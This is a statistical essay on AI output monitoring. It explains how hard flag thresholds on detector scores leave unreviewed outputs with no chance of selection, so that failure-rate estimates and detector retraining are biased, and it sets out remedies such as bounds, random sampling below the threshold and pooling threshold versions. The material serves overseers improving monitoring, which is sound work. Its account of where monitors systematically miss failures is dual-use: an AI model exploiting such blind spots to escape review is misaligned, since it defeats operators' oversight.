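# Hard flag thresholds, zero selection probabilities and lost overlap across detector versions

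## Why a hard threshold defeats importance weighting

In AI monitoring, a detector is a classifier or a second AI model that scores each output of the monitored system by how likely it is to be a failure. Depending on the system, a failure might be an invented legal citation, a security hole in generated code, or an action the operator never authorised. Experts who can reliably recognise failures are scarce, so they review the outputs with the highest scores. The simplest way to select these outputs is to set a flag threshold. An expert labels each output that scores at or above the threshold as a failure or not, and nobody reads the rest.

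Operators use the experts' labels to estimate how often the system fails, and developers use them to train the next detector. The failure rate covers everything the system produced, and the next detector will have to score everything too, but the experts read only outputs from the top of the score range. Both uses therefore depend heavily on whether the labels for those outputs can represent the rest.

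The standard correction for an unrepresentative sample is to weight each sampled item by the inverse of its probability of selection. This works even when the sample heavily favours one kind of item, and it doesn't require an explanation of why. But every item must have had some chance of selection, and a hard threshold reduces that chance to zero for most items.

### Selection probabilities and weights

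An output's selection probability is the chance that an expert reviews and labels it under the detector version in force. A detector version is one combination of scoring model and threshold, used over a stated period. The output's importance weight is one divided by its selection probability. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, explain the weight as the number of population units that a sampled unit represents, so an output with a one-in-fifty chance of review represents fifty outputs. Overlap means that every output one wants to draw conclusions about had a selection probability above zero. This condition is also known as positivity or common support in other literatures.

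The weighted estimator takes its name from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Let $N$ be the number of outputs, let $y_k$ be 1 if output $k$ is a failure and 0 if it is not, and let $\pi_k$ be its selection probability. The true failure rate is $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k$. With $S$ for the set of reviewed outputs, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of it is

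$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}.$$

To see why this works, write $I_k$ for an indicator that equals 1 if an expert reviews output $k$ and 0 otherwise. The outputs and their failures are fixed, and the only thing left to chance is which of them the experts see. The average value of $I_k$ is then $\pi_k$, and if every $\pi_k$ is positive,

$$E[\hat{\mu}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} E[I_k]\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

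$$= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi_k\,\frac{y_k}{\pi_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k = \mu.$$

On average, then, the estimate hits the true rate. Nothing in these two lines requires failures and non-failures to have similar chances of review.

The argument turns on cancelling $\pi_k$ against $\pi_k$, and for an output with $\pi_k = 0$ there is nothing to cancel. Its weight would be one divided by zero. In practice no division by zero ever happens, because the estimator sums over reviewed outputs only and this output is never among them. Its term simply drops out:

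$$E[\hat{\mu}] = \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k:\,\pi_k = 0} y_k.$$

The estimate leaves out exactly the failures that had no chance of review, and the software that computes it raises no error. Dagdoug and Haziza's first assumption about a sampling design is that every $\pi_k$ is positive. They mention that this assumption fails in settings such as web surveys, which miss households without internet access, and cut-off sampling, in which the designer deliberately excludes all units on one side of a threshold.

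A flag threshold is cut-off sampling applied to detector scores. Every output has a selection probability of one or zero, so every reviewed output has a weight of one. Weighting therefore changes nothing, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is the raw count of labelled failures divided by $N$.

### One threshold and 100,000 outputs

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs and the threshold is 0.9. 1,000 outputs score at least 0.9, and the experts find that 400 of them, or 40%, are failures. The other 99,000 contain 413 more failures, roughly one in 240. The true total is therefore 813 failures, a rate of 0.813%.

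The operator's log contains 100,000 scores, 1,000 labels and 400 failures. The weighted estimate of the failure rate is 0.4%, about half the true rate. The log would be identical whether none or all of the unflagged outputs were failures.

| Failures among the 99,000 unflagged outputs | Failures in the log | True failure rate | Share of all failures that the detector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.4% | 100% |
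| 413 | 400 | 0.813% | 49% |
| 99,000 | 400 | 99.4% | 0.4% |

Without further assumptions, the failure rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 99.4%. The last column may matter even more to whoever runs the detector, because they cannot tell from this log whether the detector catches every failure or misses half of them.

A quick way to detect the problem is to use the same estimator for the share of outputs that are *not* failures. The log has 600 of those, each with a weight of one, so the estimate is 0.6%. The two estimates should add up to 100%, but 0.4% failing and 0.6% not failing add up to only 1%. The missing 99% is the share of outputs that had no chance of review. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove a general version of this check: the average weight and the share of unsupported cases sum, in expectation, to one.

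Under a hard threshold, the overall review rate gives the wrong weights. The experts reviewed 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, so weighting by that rate counts each labelled failure as a hundred and gives 40,000 failures, nearly fifty times too many. One in a hundred is an average over outputs, most of which had no chance of review while a few were certain to be reviewed. The same mistake is harder to spot when the rate is computed within groups, such as languages or topics, and is comfortably above zero in each. Within every group the experts still saw only the outputs with the highest scores, and the score is designed to pick out likely failures. A positive rate is enough for weighting only if the reviewed outputs in each group were chosen at random.

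The interval from 0.4% to 99.4% is what econometricians call a worst-case bound. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, pointed out that when an outcome is observed only selectively, its average can still be bounded if its minimum and maximum are known. Filling in the minimum for every missing value gives the lower bound, and filling in the maximum gives the upper bound. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the interval equals the missing share, here 99 percentage points. Lowering the threshold until 10,000 outputs qualify would mean ten times as many outputs to review and still leave an interval 90 points wide.

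The early COVID-19 statistics had this form. Health authorities mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts, and Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, worked out what the results implied for whole populations. By 6 April 2020, about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. With no assumption about the untested, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places. Manski and Molinari also show that test errors widen the bounds only in proportion to the share tested, so they mattered little when at least 98% of people were untested. For the same reason, the example here treats the experts' labels as correct, since errors in 1,000 labels matter little when another 99,000 labels are missing.

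A 99.4% failure rate among the outputs is not credible, but ruling it out requires knowledge about the system or the detector that is not in the log. That knowledge is worth stating explicitly.

### What goes wrong in training

A hard threshold does more harm to the next detector than biasing a percentage. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study pipelines in which a first filter decides which items people will label, and they stress that its errors are lopsided. Letting in too many items wastes reviewers' time, but an item the filter wrongly drops can't be recovered by any later review or learned from by any model trained on the labels.

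In the example, two candidate detectors could give identical scores to the 1,000 labelled outputs, while one gives the 413 hidden failures high scores and the other gives them low scores. Their training loss would be the same, with or without importance weights, because it does not include the 413 failures. The developer would have no reason to prefer the better detector and might well pick the worse one. Deploying it with a similar threshold would also keep the same kinds of failure out of the next round of labels.

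Researchers in off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new decision rule would perform from a log that an older rule produced, have studied this in more detail. They call the older rule the logging policy; here it is the threshold. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the bias of the weighted estimator is the negative of the average reward that the new rule would earn from actions the old rule never took. They then show how far this can mislead learning. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good rule earns −0.1 on average while a bad one earns −0.7. The weighted estimate counts each missing action as zero, which is the best possible reward on this scale. If at least 60% of the bad rule's actions are ones the old rule never took, a learner that maximises the estimate may therefore return the bad rule, even with unlimited data.

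The same effect appeared in their experiments on labelled photographs and a credit-card fraud dataset. Naive weighting did worse as the old rule left out more of the possible actions. In one test, they shifted the reward scale from 0-to-1 to −1-to-0, which should make no difference, and naive weighting performed much worse. This happens because naive weighting in effect scores the missing cases as zero, whatever zero means on the chosen scale. If failures are coded as 1, it counts every unread output as fine.

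A rule with no randomness is the extreme case. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three items, which a website can show in six orders. The old rule always shows the same order. The new rule would show that order a tenth of the time, so its weight is 0.1, and the weights for the other five orders are undefined. Several methods exist for logs with patchy coverage, but according to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), they cannot handle a fully deterministic rule.

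Tanaka and colleagues find a way around the problem in their own setting. Visitors to a website click on items partly by chance, whatever order the items appear in, so one can weight by click probabilities instead of display probabilities. This relies on randomness that enters after the rule has acted. There is no such randomness for an output that no expert opens, unless another channel, such as user complaints, reveals failures with a probability that one can work out.

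### A small probability is not a zero

A selection probability of zero causes a different kind of problem from a very small one. As selection probabilities shrink towards zero, the spread of the estimates grows. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) treats this as the main drawback of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, because the variance can become very large when some selection probabilities are very small.

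If each of the 99,000 unflagged outputs instead had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of review, the experts would read about 990 more outputs and find, on average, four failures, each with a weight of 100. Each hidden failure would add $(1-\pi)/\pi = 99$ to the variance of the estimated count, for a total of 413 × 99 = 40,887. The estimate would therefore be 813 failures with a standard deviation of about 202, which is rough but enough to make a true count of 400 look doubtful.

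If each unflagged output has a one in a thousand chance of being selected, the experts read about 99 more outputs. Roughly two times out of three, they find no failures among them and the estimate is 400, as before. Otherwise it is at least 1,400. The average over many repetitions is still 813, but the standard deviation is about 642, so any single estimate is close to useless.

More data would reduce the relative error from 79% of the true count to 8% if the same arrangement ran over ten million outputs with the same failure rates. With the threshold alone, those ten million outputs would yield 100,000 labels and 40,000 failures, but the failure rate could still be anywhere between 0.4% and 99.4%. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes statistical problems, which a larger sample would reduce, from identification problems, which would remain even with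 a sample of unlimited size. Solving an identification problem requires either new knowledge of the population or a new way of sampling it.

The usual remedies for unstable weights, such as capping the largest ones, are meant to reduce variance. Sachdeva and colleagues state explicitly that missing support causes bias, which these remedies do not reduce. A hard threshold also produces no large weights to cap.

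### Four responses

Someone with such a log can restrict the conclusion to the covered outputs, report bounds, extrapolate with a model, or collect new labels at random.

Restricting the conclusion to the flagged outputs is entirely sound and takes no extra work. Exactly 40% of the outputs that scored at least 0.9 were failures. That figure is enough to plan the experts' workload or decide whether false alarms are tolerable, but it doesn't measure how many failures the detector misses. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, makes the general objection that discarding the unsupported cases changes the population under study, which is no help when those cases are the ones of interest. Its example is hidden positives, and hidden failures are the same kind of case.

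Bounds answer the original question with a range instead of a single number. Their usefulness depends on the assumptions one is willing to make. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to have caught the virus than tested people, which is hard to dispute when testing favours the sick. Together with a range for test accuracy, this assumption lowered the upper bounds on the infection rate to 51.7% in Illinois, 64.5% in New York and 51.0% in Italy. The equivalent assumption for a detector is that unflagged outputs fail no more often than flagged ones. Any useful detector should meet this assumption on average, though perhaps not for every kind of output. In the example, it lowers the upper bound from 99.4% to 40%, which is a large improvement, but the range is still too wide to be of much use to the operator.

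Tighter bounds need stronger assumptions. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the quantity of interest into a part that the log identifies, which they estimate by weighting, and a part that it does not, which they bound by limiting how fast the average outcome can change from one case to a similar one. Suppose outputs just above 0.9 fail 10% of the time, and assume that the failure rate changes by at most 5 percentage points for every 0.1 of score. At a score of 0.8 the rate then lies between 5% and 15%. At 0.5 it lies between 0% and 30%, and the bound is looser still at lower scores, where most outputs of a working system would fall. The 5-point limit also needs a justification. Manski observes that assuming the rate varies smoothly is not enough, because smoothness alone does not limit how much the rate can change over a given distance in score.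 Khan and colleagues suggest varying the limit and reporting how the bounds respond, which shows how strong an assumption each conclusion requires.

Extrapolation replaces the bounds with a prediction. One fits a model to the labelled outputs, predicts a failure probability for each unlabelled one, and adds the predictions to the 400 known failures. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the bias of such an estimate is the model's average error over the unsupported cases. If the model is right there, the problem is solved. But a model that puts the failure rate below the threshold at 0.1% and another that puts it at 2% can fit the 1,000 labels equally well, and they imply 99 and 1,980 hidden failures respectively. Manski points out that data cannot expose a model that fails only where there are no observations. One can argue about which model is more plausible, or collect data where the two disagree.

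Sub-threshold sampling sends randomly chosen unflagged outputs to review with a known, recorded probability. Every selection probability is then positive, so the two-line proof is valid again. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, without assumptions about where failures occur, only labels from the excluded outputs can support a useful bound on what a filter missed. The obvious objection is the extra work. If each unflagged output had a one-in-a-hundred chance of review, the experts in the example would nearly double their workload to find about four failures.

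Most operators would like to avoid that expense, and many can draw on something the example leaves out, which is that thresholds rarely stay fixed. A team might start at 0.9, drop to 0.6 when it hires more reviewers, and go back up when the backlog grows. An output that scores 0.7 is never reviewed at the first threshold and always reviewed at the second. Its pooled selection probability, the average over all versions weighted by the number of outputs each one scored, is therefore strictly between zero and one, which gives it a usable weight. It is less clear whether a series of fixed rules can be treated as random selection, particularly under drift, when the outputs or their failure rates change from one period to the next. There may also be an uncovered region of outputs that no version would have flagged. The remaining questions are how much of the missing coverage moving thresholds recover,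 under what conditions, and when random sampling below the threshold is unavoidable.

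## Advertising logs: treating changing fixed rules as if they were random

Online advertising gave researchers an early reason to ask whether a sequence of fixed rules can stand in for random selection. When someone opens a web page, the advertising company's system picks an ad by a fixed formula and logs whether the visitor clicks. The log doesn't show whether the visitor would have clicked on a different ad. A company that wants to know how a new formula would perform has click data only for the ads its old formulas picked, much as an operator has labels only for flagged outputs.

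Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) pointed out in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* that such a log can still be useful if the company changed its formula along the way. In their simplest case, the system always shows ad A on day 1 and ad B on day 2, with the same number of visits each day. The system never picks an ad at random. But if the visitors on both days are alike, the day on which someone arrives is effectively random, so one can analyse the log as if the system had shown each ad with probability one half.

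Suppose, for example, that each day brings 500 visits to sports pages and 500 to news pages. Visitors click on ad A 4% of the time on sports pages and 2% of the time on news pages. They click on ad B 1% of the time on sports pages and 3% of the time on news pages. The company wants to evaluate a rule it has never used, which shows A on sports pages and B on news pages. The log contains 20 clicks on A from sports pages on day 1 and 15 clicks on B from news pages on day 2. Each click has a weight of two, so the estimate is 70 clicks in 2,000 visits, or 3.5%. This equals the rule's true click rate and is higher than the rate on either day of the log (3% and 2%).

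### The theorem and its proof

Let $x_t$ be the page at event $t$, $a_t$ the ad shown there, and $r_t$ the reward, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Behind each event lies a full set of rewards $r_a$, one for every ad the system could have shown, and $D$ is the distribution that generates pages together with these rewards. The rule in force at event $t$ shows ad $a$ on page $x$ with probability $\pi_t(a \mid x)$, which is zero or one if the rule is fixed. Averaging over all $N$ events gives the pooled probability

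$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \pi_t(a \mid x).$$

For a new rule $h$, which would show ad $h(x)$ on page $x$, the estimated click rate is

$$\hat{V}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w(x_t, a_t)\, r_t\, \mathbf{1}\{h(x_t) = a_t\}.$$

The indicator keeps only the events where the old rule showed the ad that the new rule would have chosen. The weight $w$ is one divided by an estimate of the pooled probability, and a floor on that estimate limits how large the weight can get.

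Theorem 3.1 of Strehl and colleagues covers any sequence of rules, random or fixed, and any estimate of the pooled probability:

$$E[\hat{V}(h)] = E_{(x,r)\sim D,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,w(x,a)\, r_a\, \mathbf{1}\{h(x)=a\}\,\big].$$

The left side is the average estimate from logs like the real one, in which a series of fixed rules chose the ads. The right side is the average estimate from an imaginary log in which a single rule drew every ad at random with the pooled probabilities. The theorem is that the two sides are equal.

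The proof starts from the imaginary log and works back to the real one. Abbreviate the expression in square brackets as $g(x,a,r)$. Averaging it over a randomly drawn ad means adding up $g$ over all ads, each multiplied by its pooled probability. Substituting the definition of that probability and changing the order of summation gives

$$E_D\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, g(x,a,r)\Big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} E_D\Big[\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid x)\, g(x,a,r)\Big].$$

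Each term on the right is now the average of $g$ when the rule in force at event $t$ is applied to a page drawn from $D$. The last step replaces this page with the one the visitor opened at event $t$. This is valid only if that page and its rewards came from $D$, the same distribution as at every other event. If they did, the sum is the average of $\hat{V}(h)$ over real logs, which completes the proof.

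When the weights are exactly $1/\pi$ and the new rule only chooses ads with a positive pooled probability, $\pi$ cancels as it did in the Horvitz-Thompson proof, and the estimate is correct on average. Strehl and colleagues describe the method as substituting randomness in the world for randomness in the algorithm. That description is fair, but the substitution is risky because a company controls the randomness in its algorithm and not the randomness in the world.

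### A month of real ads

The researchers tested the method on about a month of logs from an online advertising company, training on 35 million events and testing on 19 million later ones. The logs covered roughly 880,000 ads and 3.4 million web pages, and the test used only the most prominent ad on each page. The researchers did not know the company's rules, so they estimated an ad's pooled probability on a page as the share of visits to that page in which the ad appeared.

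They then compared three ways of choosing ads. The "learned" rule used a click model trained with importance weights and chose only among ads that had appeared on the page. The "random" rule picked at random from the same ads. The "naive" rule used an ordinary click model and could choose any ad, including those that had never appeared on the page.

| Rule | Floor on estimated probabilities | Estimated click rate | 95% interval |
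|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.01 | 1.93% | 1.87% to 2.06% |
| Random | 0.01 | 1.54% | 1.49% to 1.66% |
| Learned | 0.05 | 1.32% | 1.29% to 1.37% |
| Random | 0.05 | 1.11% | 1.09% to 1.16% |
| Naive | 0.05 | 0% | 0% to 0.71% |

The learned rule beat the random one at both floors, and the intervals do not overlap, which is encouraging. The naive rule's score of zero needs more careful interpretation, because the estimator assigns zero to any ad that never appeared on the page, however good it would have been. Strehl and colleagues considered whether the naive rule had chosen good ads that were never shown, but they examined its choices and found them implausible. They evaluated this rule on only 8,373 events because each evaluation required a lot of computation.

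The estimated click rates are less trustworthy than their ordering. The company's own system had a click rate of 2.13% on the test events, above every estimate in the table, but the floor pushes the estimates down. The set of ads also changed during the month, so the logs did not satisfy the theorem's condition exactly. Nobody used the learned rule to choose ads for visitors, so the experiment has no true click rate to compare with the 1.93% estimate.

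### From ads to flags

A detector has two actions, sending an output to an expert or leaving it unread. The reward is 1 if the output is a failure, and the log records the reward only after review. The failure rate is therefore the value of the rule "review everything", which nobody has ever used.

Let version $v$ have threshold $c_v$ and score $n_v$ of the $N$ outputs. If the scoring model stays the same and only the threshold moves, the pooled selection probability of an output with score $s$ is

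$$\pi(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v:\, c_v \le s} n_v.$$

This is the share of outputs that the detector scored while the threshold was at or below $s$. It is zero when $s$ is below the lowest threshold used, rises with $s$, and reaches one at the highest threshold.

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs score at least 0.9, and 400 of those are failures. Suppose another 4,000 score between 0.6 and 0.9 and include 200 failures, which leaves 213 failures among the 95,000 outputs below 0.6. The operator uses a threshold of 0.9 for the first 50,000 outputs and 0.6 for the rest, and both halves contain the same mix. The experts see all 400 failures at the top, each with a weight of one. Between 0.6 and 0.9 they see only the second half's 100 failures, but the pooled selection probability there is one half, so each has a weight of two. The estimate is therefore 600 failures, which matches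 the number at or above 0.6 but omits the 213 below it.

Horvitz and Thompson's approach leads to the same weights. If we keep the same 100,000 outputs but shuffle the order in which they arrive, an output that scores 0.7 has a probability of one half of landing in the second half and being reviewed. This is its selection probability in the ordinary sense. In the real log the order was fixed, and an output that scored 0.7 in the first half had no chance of review. Pooling treats the real order as if it had been shuffled.

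The moving threshold added less than it may seem. An operator who used only the second half, when the threshold was 0.6, would find 300 failures in 50,000 outputs, the same rate of 0.6%. When the score is fixed, a lower threshold flags everything a higher one does, so the version with the lowest threshold covers the same range of scores as all the versions together. Pooling the versions adds 500 labels at high scores, which makes the estimate more precise, and it extends the conclusion to the first half, but it adds no labels at scores below 0.6.

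Coverage grows further only if the scoring model changes too, because a new model may flag outputs that the old one ranked low. An output's pooled selection probability is then the share of all outputs that were scored by versions that would have flagged this one. To compute it, the operator has to keep every old model working and run each one on every reviewed output. The same difficulty arises in particle physics, where experiments redefine their selection rules between periods of data taking.

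### When the threshold follows the failures

The theorem requires that outputs come from the same distribution throughout and that the rules not depend on the data under evaluation. A team violates both conditions if it lowers its threshold because failures have become more common, even though lowering it is sensible.

The same 4,000 outputs between 0.6 and 0.9 might instead have 50 of their 200 failures in the first half and 150 in the second. The operator notices more failures among the highest scores and lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 at the halfway point. The experts find the 150 later failures, and each counts twice. The estimate for this score range is therefore 300 failures, 50% more than the actual 200.

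Another operator with the same outputs might start with a threshold of 0.6 and raise it to 0.9 when the rising number of failures creates a backlog. This operator finds the 50 early failures and doubles that count to estimate 100. The system and its failures are the same in both cases, but one estimate is three times the other. A longer log with the same pattern would not bring the estimates closer.

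If the operator had tossed a coin to decide which half would get the lower threshold, the two estimates would have been equally likely and their average would be correct. The toss makes 1/2 a true selection probability, however failures vary over time. A single toss would still leave the estimate 100 failures too high or too low, but a new toss each day would average out most of that error. The chance of a low threshold could even depend on recent failures, as long as it is never zero and the operator records it and weights by it. Randomizing the threshold still provides no coverage below the lower of the two thresholds.

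Changing the threshold in response to the labels can bias the estimate even when the system itself never changes. Suppose failures scoring between 0.6 and 0.9 arrive at a steady average of 100 per half, and the operator starts with a threshold of 0.6. The first half contains either 90 or 110 of these failures, with equal probability. If it contains 110, the operator keeps the threshold at 0.6 and finds about 100 more, for an estimate of 210. If it contains 90, the operator raises the threshold to 0.9 and the 90 failures count double, for an estimate of 180. The average estimate is 195 instead of 200, because a low first count is doubled while a high one is added to a second count that is average on expectation. The bias is small here, but it is proportionally larger when failures are scarce. If the first half contains one or three failures with equal probability, and two are expected per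 half, the average estimate is 3.5 instead of 4.

Strehl and colleagues explicitly assume that this problem does not arise. They contrast their method with *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008), which allows rules that adapt to past results, but only if the choice of ad does not depend on the page. A threshold cannot meet that requirement because it is designed to treat outputs differently. On whether any estimator can handle rules that both adapt and depend on the input, Strehl and colleagues write that "the most generic answer is no", though some natural restriction might make it possible.

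An operator can look for signs of drift by comparing failure rates at scores of at least 0.9, where both versions in the example review every output. If there is no drift, the rate should be about 40% in each half. A jump from 40% to 60% would be a strong warning against using labels from one half for the other. A steady 40% would be weaker evidence that there is no drift, because a new kind of failure might appear only at lower scores.

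Changes in the mix of outputs are easier to correct than changes in how often similar outputs fail. The detector scores every output, so the log shows whether the second half has twice as many outputs scoring around 0.7. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* corrects for such changes in the pooled probability by weighting each old rule by its number of cases and by how common that kind of case was in that rule's data compared with the data of interest. This type of correction cannot reveal that outputs scoring 0.7 failed three times as often in a period when nobody read them.

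A simpler mistake is to compute the pooled probabilities on one stretch of the log and apply the weights to another. Strehl and colleagues give an extreme example in which ad A runs out of budget after day 1 and only ad B appears on day 2. The pooled probability of each ad is one half. Using this figure to evaluate day 2 alone counts every click on B twice and makes the old system look twice as good as it was. A rule that always shows A would get an estimate of zero, even if A is the better ad. An operator makes the same mistake by pooling over a year and then using those weights to report last month's failure rate.

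### The floor under the weights

When an ad rarely appears on a page, a small error in its estimated probability greatly changes its weight. Strehl and colleagues therefore divide by the estimate or by a fixed number $\tau$, whichever is larger. In their analysis, the possible error from a wrong estimate scales with $1/\tau$. If the estimate equals $\tau$ and the true probability is 0.005 higher, the result is 50% too high with $\tau = 0.01$ but only 10% too high with $\tau = 0.05$.

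The price is a bias in a known direction. An ad that appears on 1% of a page's visits should have a weight of 100, but a floor of 0.05 limits the weight to 20, so the ad gets a fifth of the credit it deserves. With the pooled probabilities known exactly, Lemma 3.1 becomes

$$E_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(h(x)\mid x) \ge \tau\}\, V^h(x)\big] \le E[\hat{V}(h)] \le V(h),$$

where $V^h(x)$ is the click rate of rule $h$ on page $x$ and $V(h)$ is its overall click rate. Ads with enough coverage count in full, ads with thin coverage count in part, and ads with none count as zero. The random rule in the experiment shows how much this can matter. It chose among the same ads at both floors, so its drop from 1.54% to 1.11% comes entirely from the change of floor.

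This bias is useful to an advertiser because it makes the estimate conservative. The estimate never greatly overstates a new rule's value, so choosing the rule with the highest estimate is reasonably safe. However, the advertiser may miss an excellent rule that relies on rarely shown ads, and so lose some revenue.

When the estimate counts failures, the same bias makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose the threshold drops to 0.3 on one day in a hundred and otherwise never goes below 0.6. Outputs scoring between 0.3 and 0.6 then have a pooled selection probability of 0.01. With a floor of 0.05, the estimate includes only a fifth of their failures, and this is the score range the operator knows least about. There is also less reason to use a floor here, because an operator who records the thresholds can calculate the pooled probabilities instead of estimating them, so the floor only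 limits variance.

Counting sound outputs instead of failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a lower one. In the example with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, the experts find 600 sound outputs at the top and 1,900 in the range below, where each counts double. This gives 4,400 sound outputs, or 4.4%, so the failure rate is at most 95.6%. Together with the 0.6% from the direct count, this is Manski's worst-case bound for the log with two thresholds.

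### What later methods use instead

Researchers have since developed methods for logs in which no rule ever tried certain actions, or in which a single fixed rule applied throughout. Each method relies on something other than variation in the rules, and expert review doesn't always have an equivalent.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies for unsupported actions, meaning those the old rule never took. The first forbids the new rule from taking them, the second fills in their missing rewards with a guess or a model, and the third considers only new rules that rarely take them. Forbidding unsupported actions performed poorly in their experiments, probably because it often removed the best ones. Filling in rewards from a regression model worked better, but accuracy fell substantially when they withheld some of the model's input features. They recommend the third remedy because it did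 well throughout and needs no model of the rewards.

This remedy suits an advertiser, who can choose a rule close to those already used. Someone who wants the overall failure rate has to evaluate the rule "review everything", and 95% of that rule's choices are unsupported in the example. The remedy does help with decisions about the detector itself. Because outputs scoring above 0.6 all have a positive pooled probability, the log can show how many failures a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8 would catch and how many false alarms it would raise. A new scoring model can be compared in the same way if most of what it flags lies in that range.

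Even a single threshold creates a small natural experiment at the cut-off, because almost identical cases fall on either side of it. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses this to evaluate new rules from the log of one fixed rule. The method averages the old rule's choices over a small neighbourhood around each case. Where this average is strictly between zero and one, the old rule took both actions on similar cases, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the effect of the action.

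They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered a coupon to new customers whose predicted response was in the top 80%. A plain comparison suggested that the coupon reduced spending by 17% of the average, apparently because the rule tended to select people who were unlikely to buy anything. Comparing customers near the cut-off gave estimates between +35% and +92%, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. The narrowest neighbourhood contained 2,758 of the 89,486 customers, and its estimate of +35% had a standard error of 59 percentage points, so it is compatible with no effect. The widest gave an estimate of +72% with a standard error of 21 points.

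Extending the estimate from customers near the cut-off to all customers also requires assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. Narita and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, their estimate holds only at the cut-off. Expert review provides less data. Mercari could see what customers without a coupon spent, but outputs just below the threshold have no labels to compare with those just above it. If we assume that the failure rate changes smoothly with the score, outputs just below 0.9 fail about as often as those just above it, which helps in deciding whether to lower the threshold slightly. Assuming a constant effect would mean that the failure rate is the same at every score, which would make the detector useless. If outputs just above 0.9 fail 10% of the time, this assumption implies 9,900 failures among the 99,000 unflagged outputs, when there are actually 413.

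The ad with the highest score wins an auction, but whether a given score is the highest depends on who else is bidding, which varies independently of the rule. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distribution of the best competing score and derives approximate selection probabilities from it. When checked against a two-week live test at the Korean internet company NAVER, the method correctly predicted whether the new model would raise or lower the click rate 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a version that fits standard probability distributions to the bids. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 11 days out of 14, a difference of two days. The typical size of the error was practically the same for both methods.

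Yeom and colleagues note that using their approach elsewhere requires an equivalent of the market price. A detector with a fixed threshold has none, since outputs do not compete for review, but a review team with fixed capacity does. If the experts read the 50 highest-scoring outputs every day, the effective threshold is the score of the 50th, so an output that scores 0.7 is reviewed on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Its pooled selection probability is then the share of outputs scored on days when 0.7 was enough. This works as long as similar outputs do not fail more often on busy days. A serious incident would violate this condition, because it fills the queue with high scores while lower-scoring outputs also deserve more attention.

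Tanaka and colleagues weight rankings by click probabilities. In their toy example, the old rule always puts a certain item third, where visitors click on it 20% of the time. The new rule would give it a 48% chance of a click, so its weight is 48/20, or 2.4. The method is unbiased if every item that visitors might click under the new rule also had some chance of a click under the old one, and if an item's value after the click does not depend on the other items in the list. When they tested the method on data from a video app, with both rules fixed, a noticeable bias remained because the first condition did not fully hold. The closest analogue in expert review is a queue that experts work through until they run out of time. Even items near the bottom of such a queue have some chance of being read, but outputs below the flag threshold never enter it.

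One can also fill in missing labels with data from elsewhere. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* combines logs from several hospitals, countries or groups of users, so that data from one place can cover actions never tried in another. In an experiment with a single logged case per action in the place of interest, the method's mean squared error was about one seventh of that of the best competing method. The estimate is unbiased if a model correctly predicts how expected rewards differ between places, but the authors do not expect this to hold in practice. For a detector, this would mean using labels from another team that runs the same system with a lower threshold. The operator would then have to make an assumption about how the two deployments differ at low scores, with no labels of its own there to check it.

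An operator can plan for coverage before collecting the log. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a tradeoff between reward and coverage, in which concentrating on high-reward actions reduces variance but risks missing actions that a later rule may take. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 for half of the outputs required 2,000 extra reviews and found 100 extra failures, but left 95% of the outputs uncovered. If the operator had kept the threshold at 0.9 and used the same 2,000 reviews on randomly chosen unflagged outputs, the experts would have found only about eight extra failures, but no outputs would have been left uncovered. The estimate of the total would have been 813 on average, with a standard deviation of about 142.

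## Particle colliders: combining triggers with different thresholds

Particle physicists routinely keep a high threshold and sample at random below it, with the sampling built into the instrument. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside the ATLAS experiment. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event, and ATLAS can store only a tiny share of these events. Custom electronics first cut the flow to about 100,000 events a second, and software on some 60,000 processor cores then cuts it to about 3,000 (Toffolin, 2026, *The ATLAS Trigger System*). Physicists call the whole selection system the trigger, and they also call each rule in it a trigger.

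Physicists have to plan their coverage before they collect any data, because a rejected event is permanently lost. An unread AI output, by contrast, usually stays in the log, where someone can review it later.

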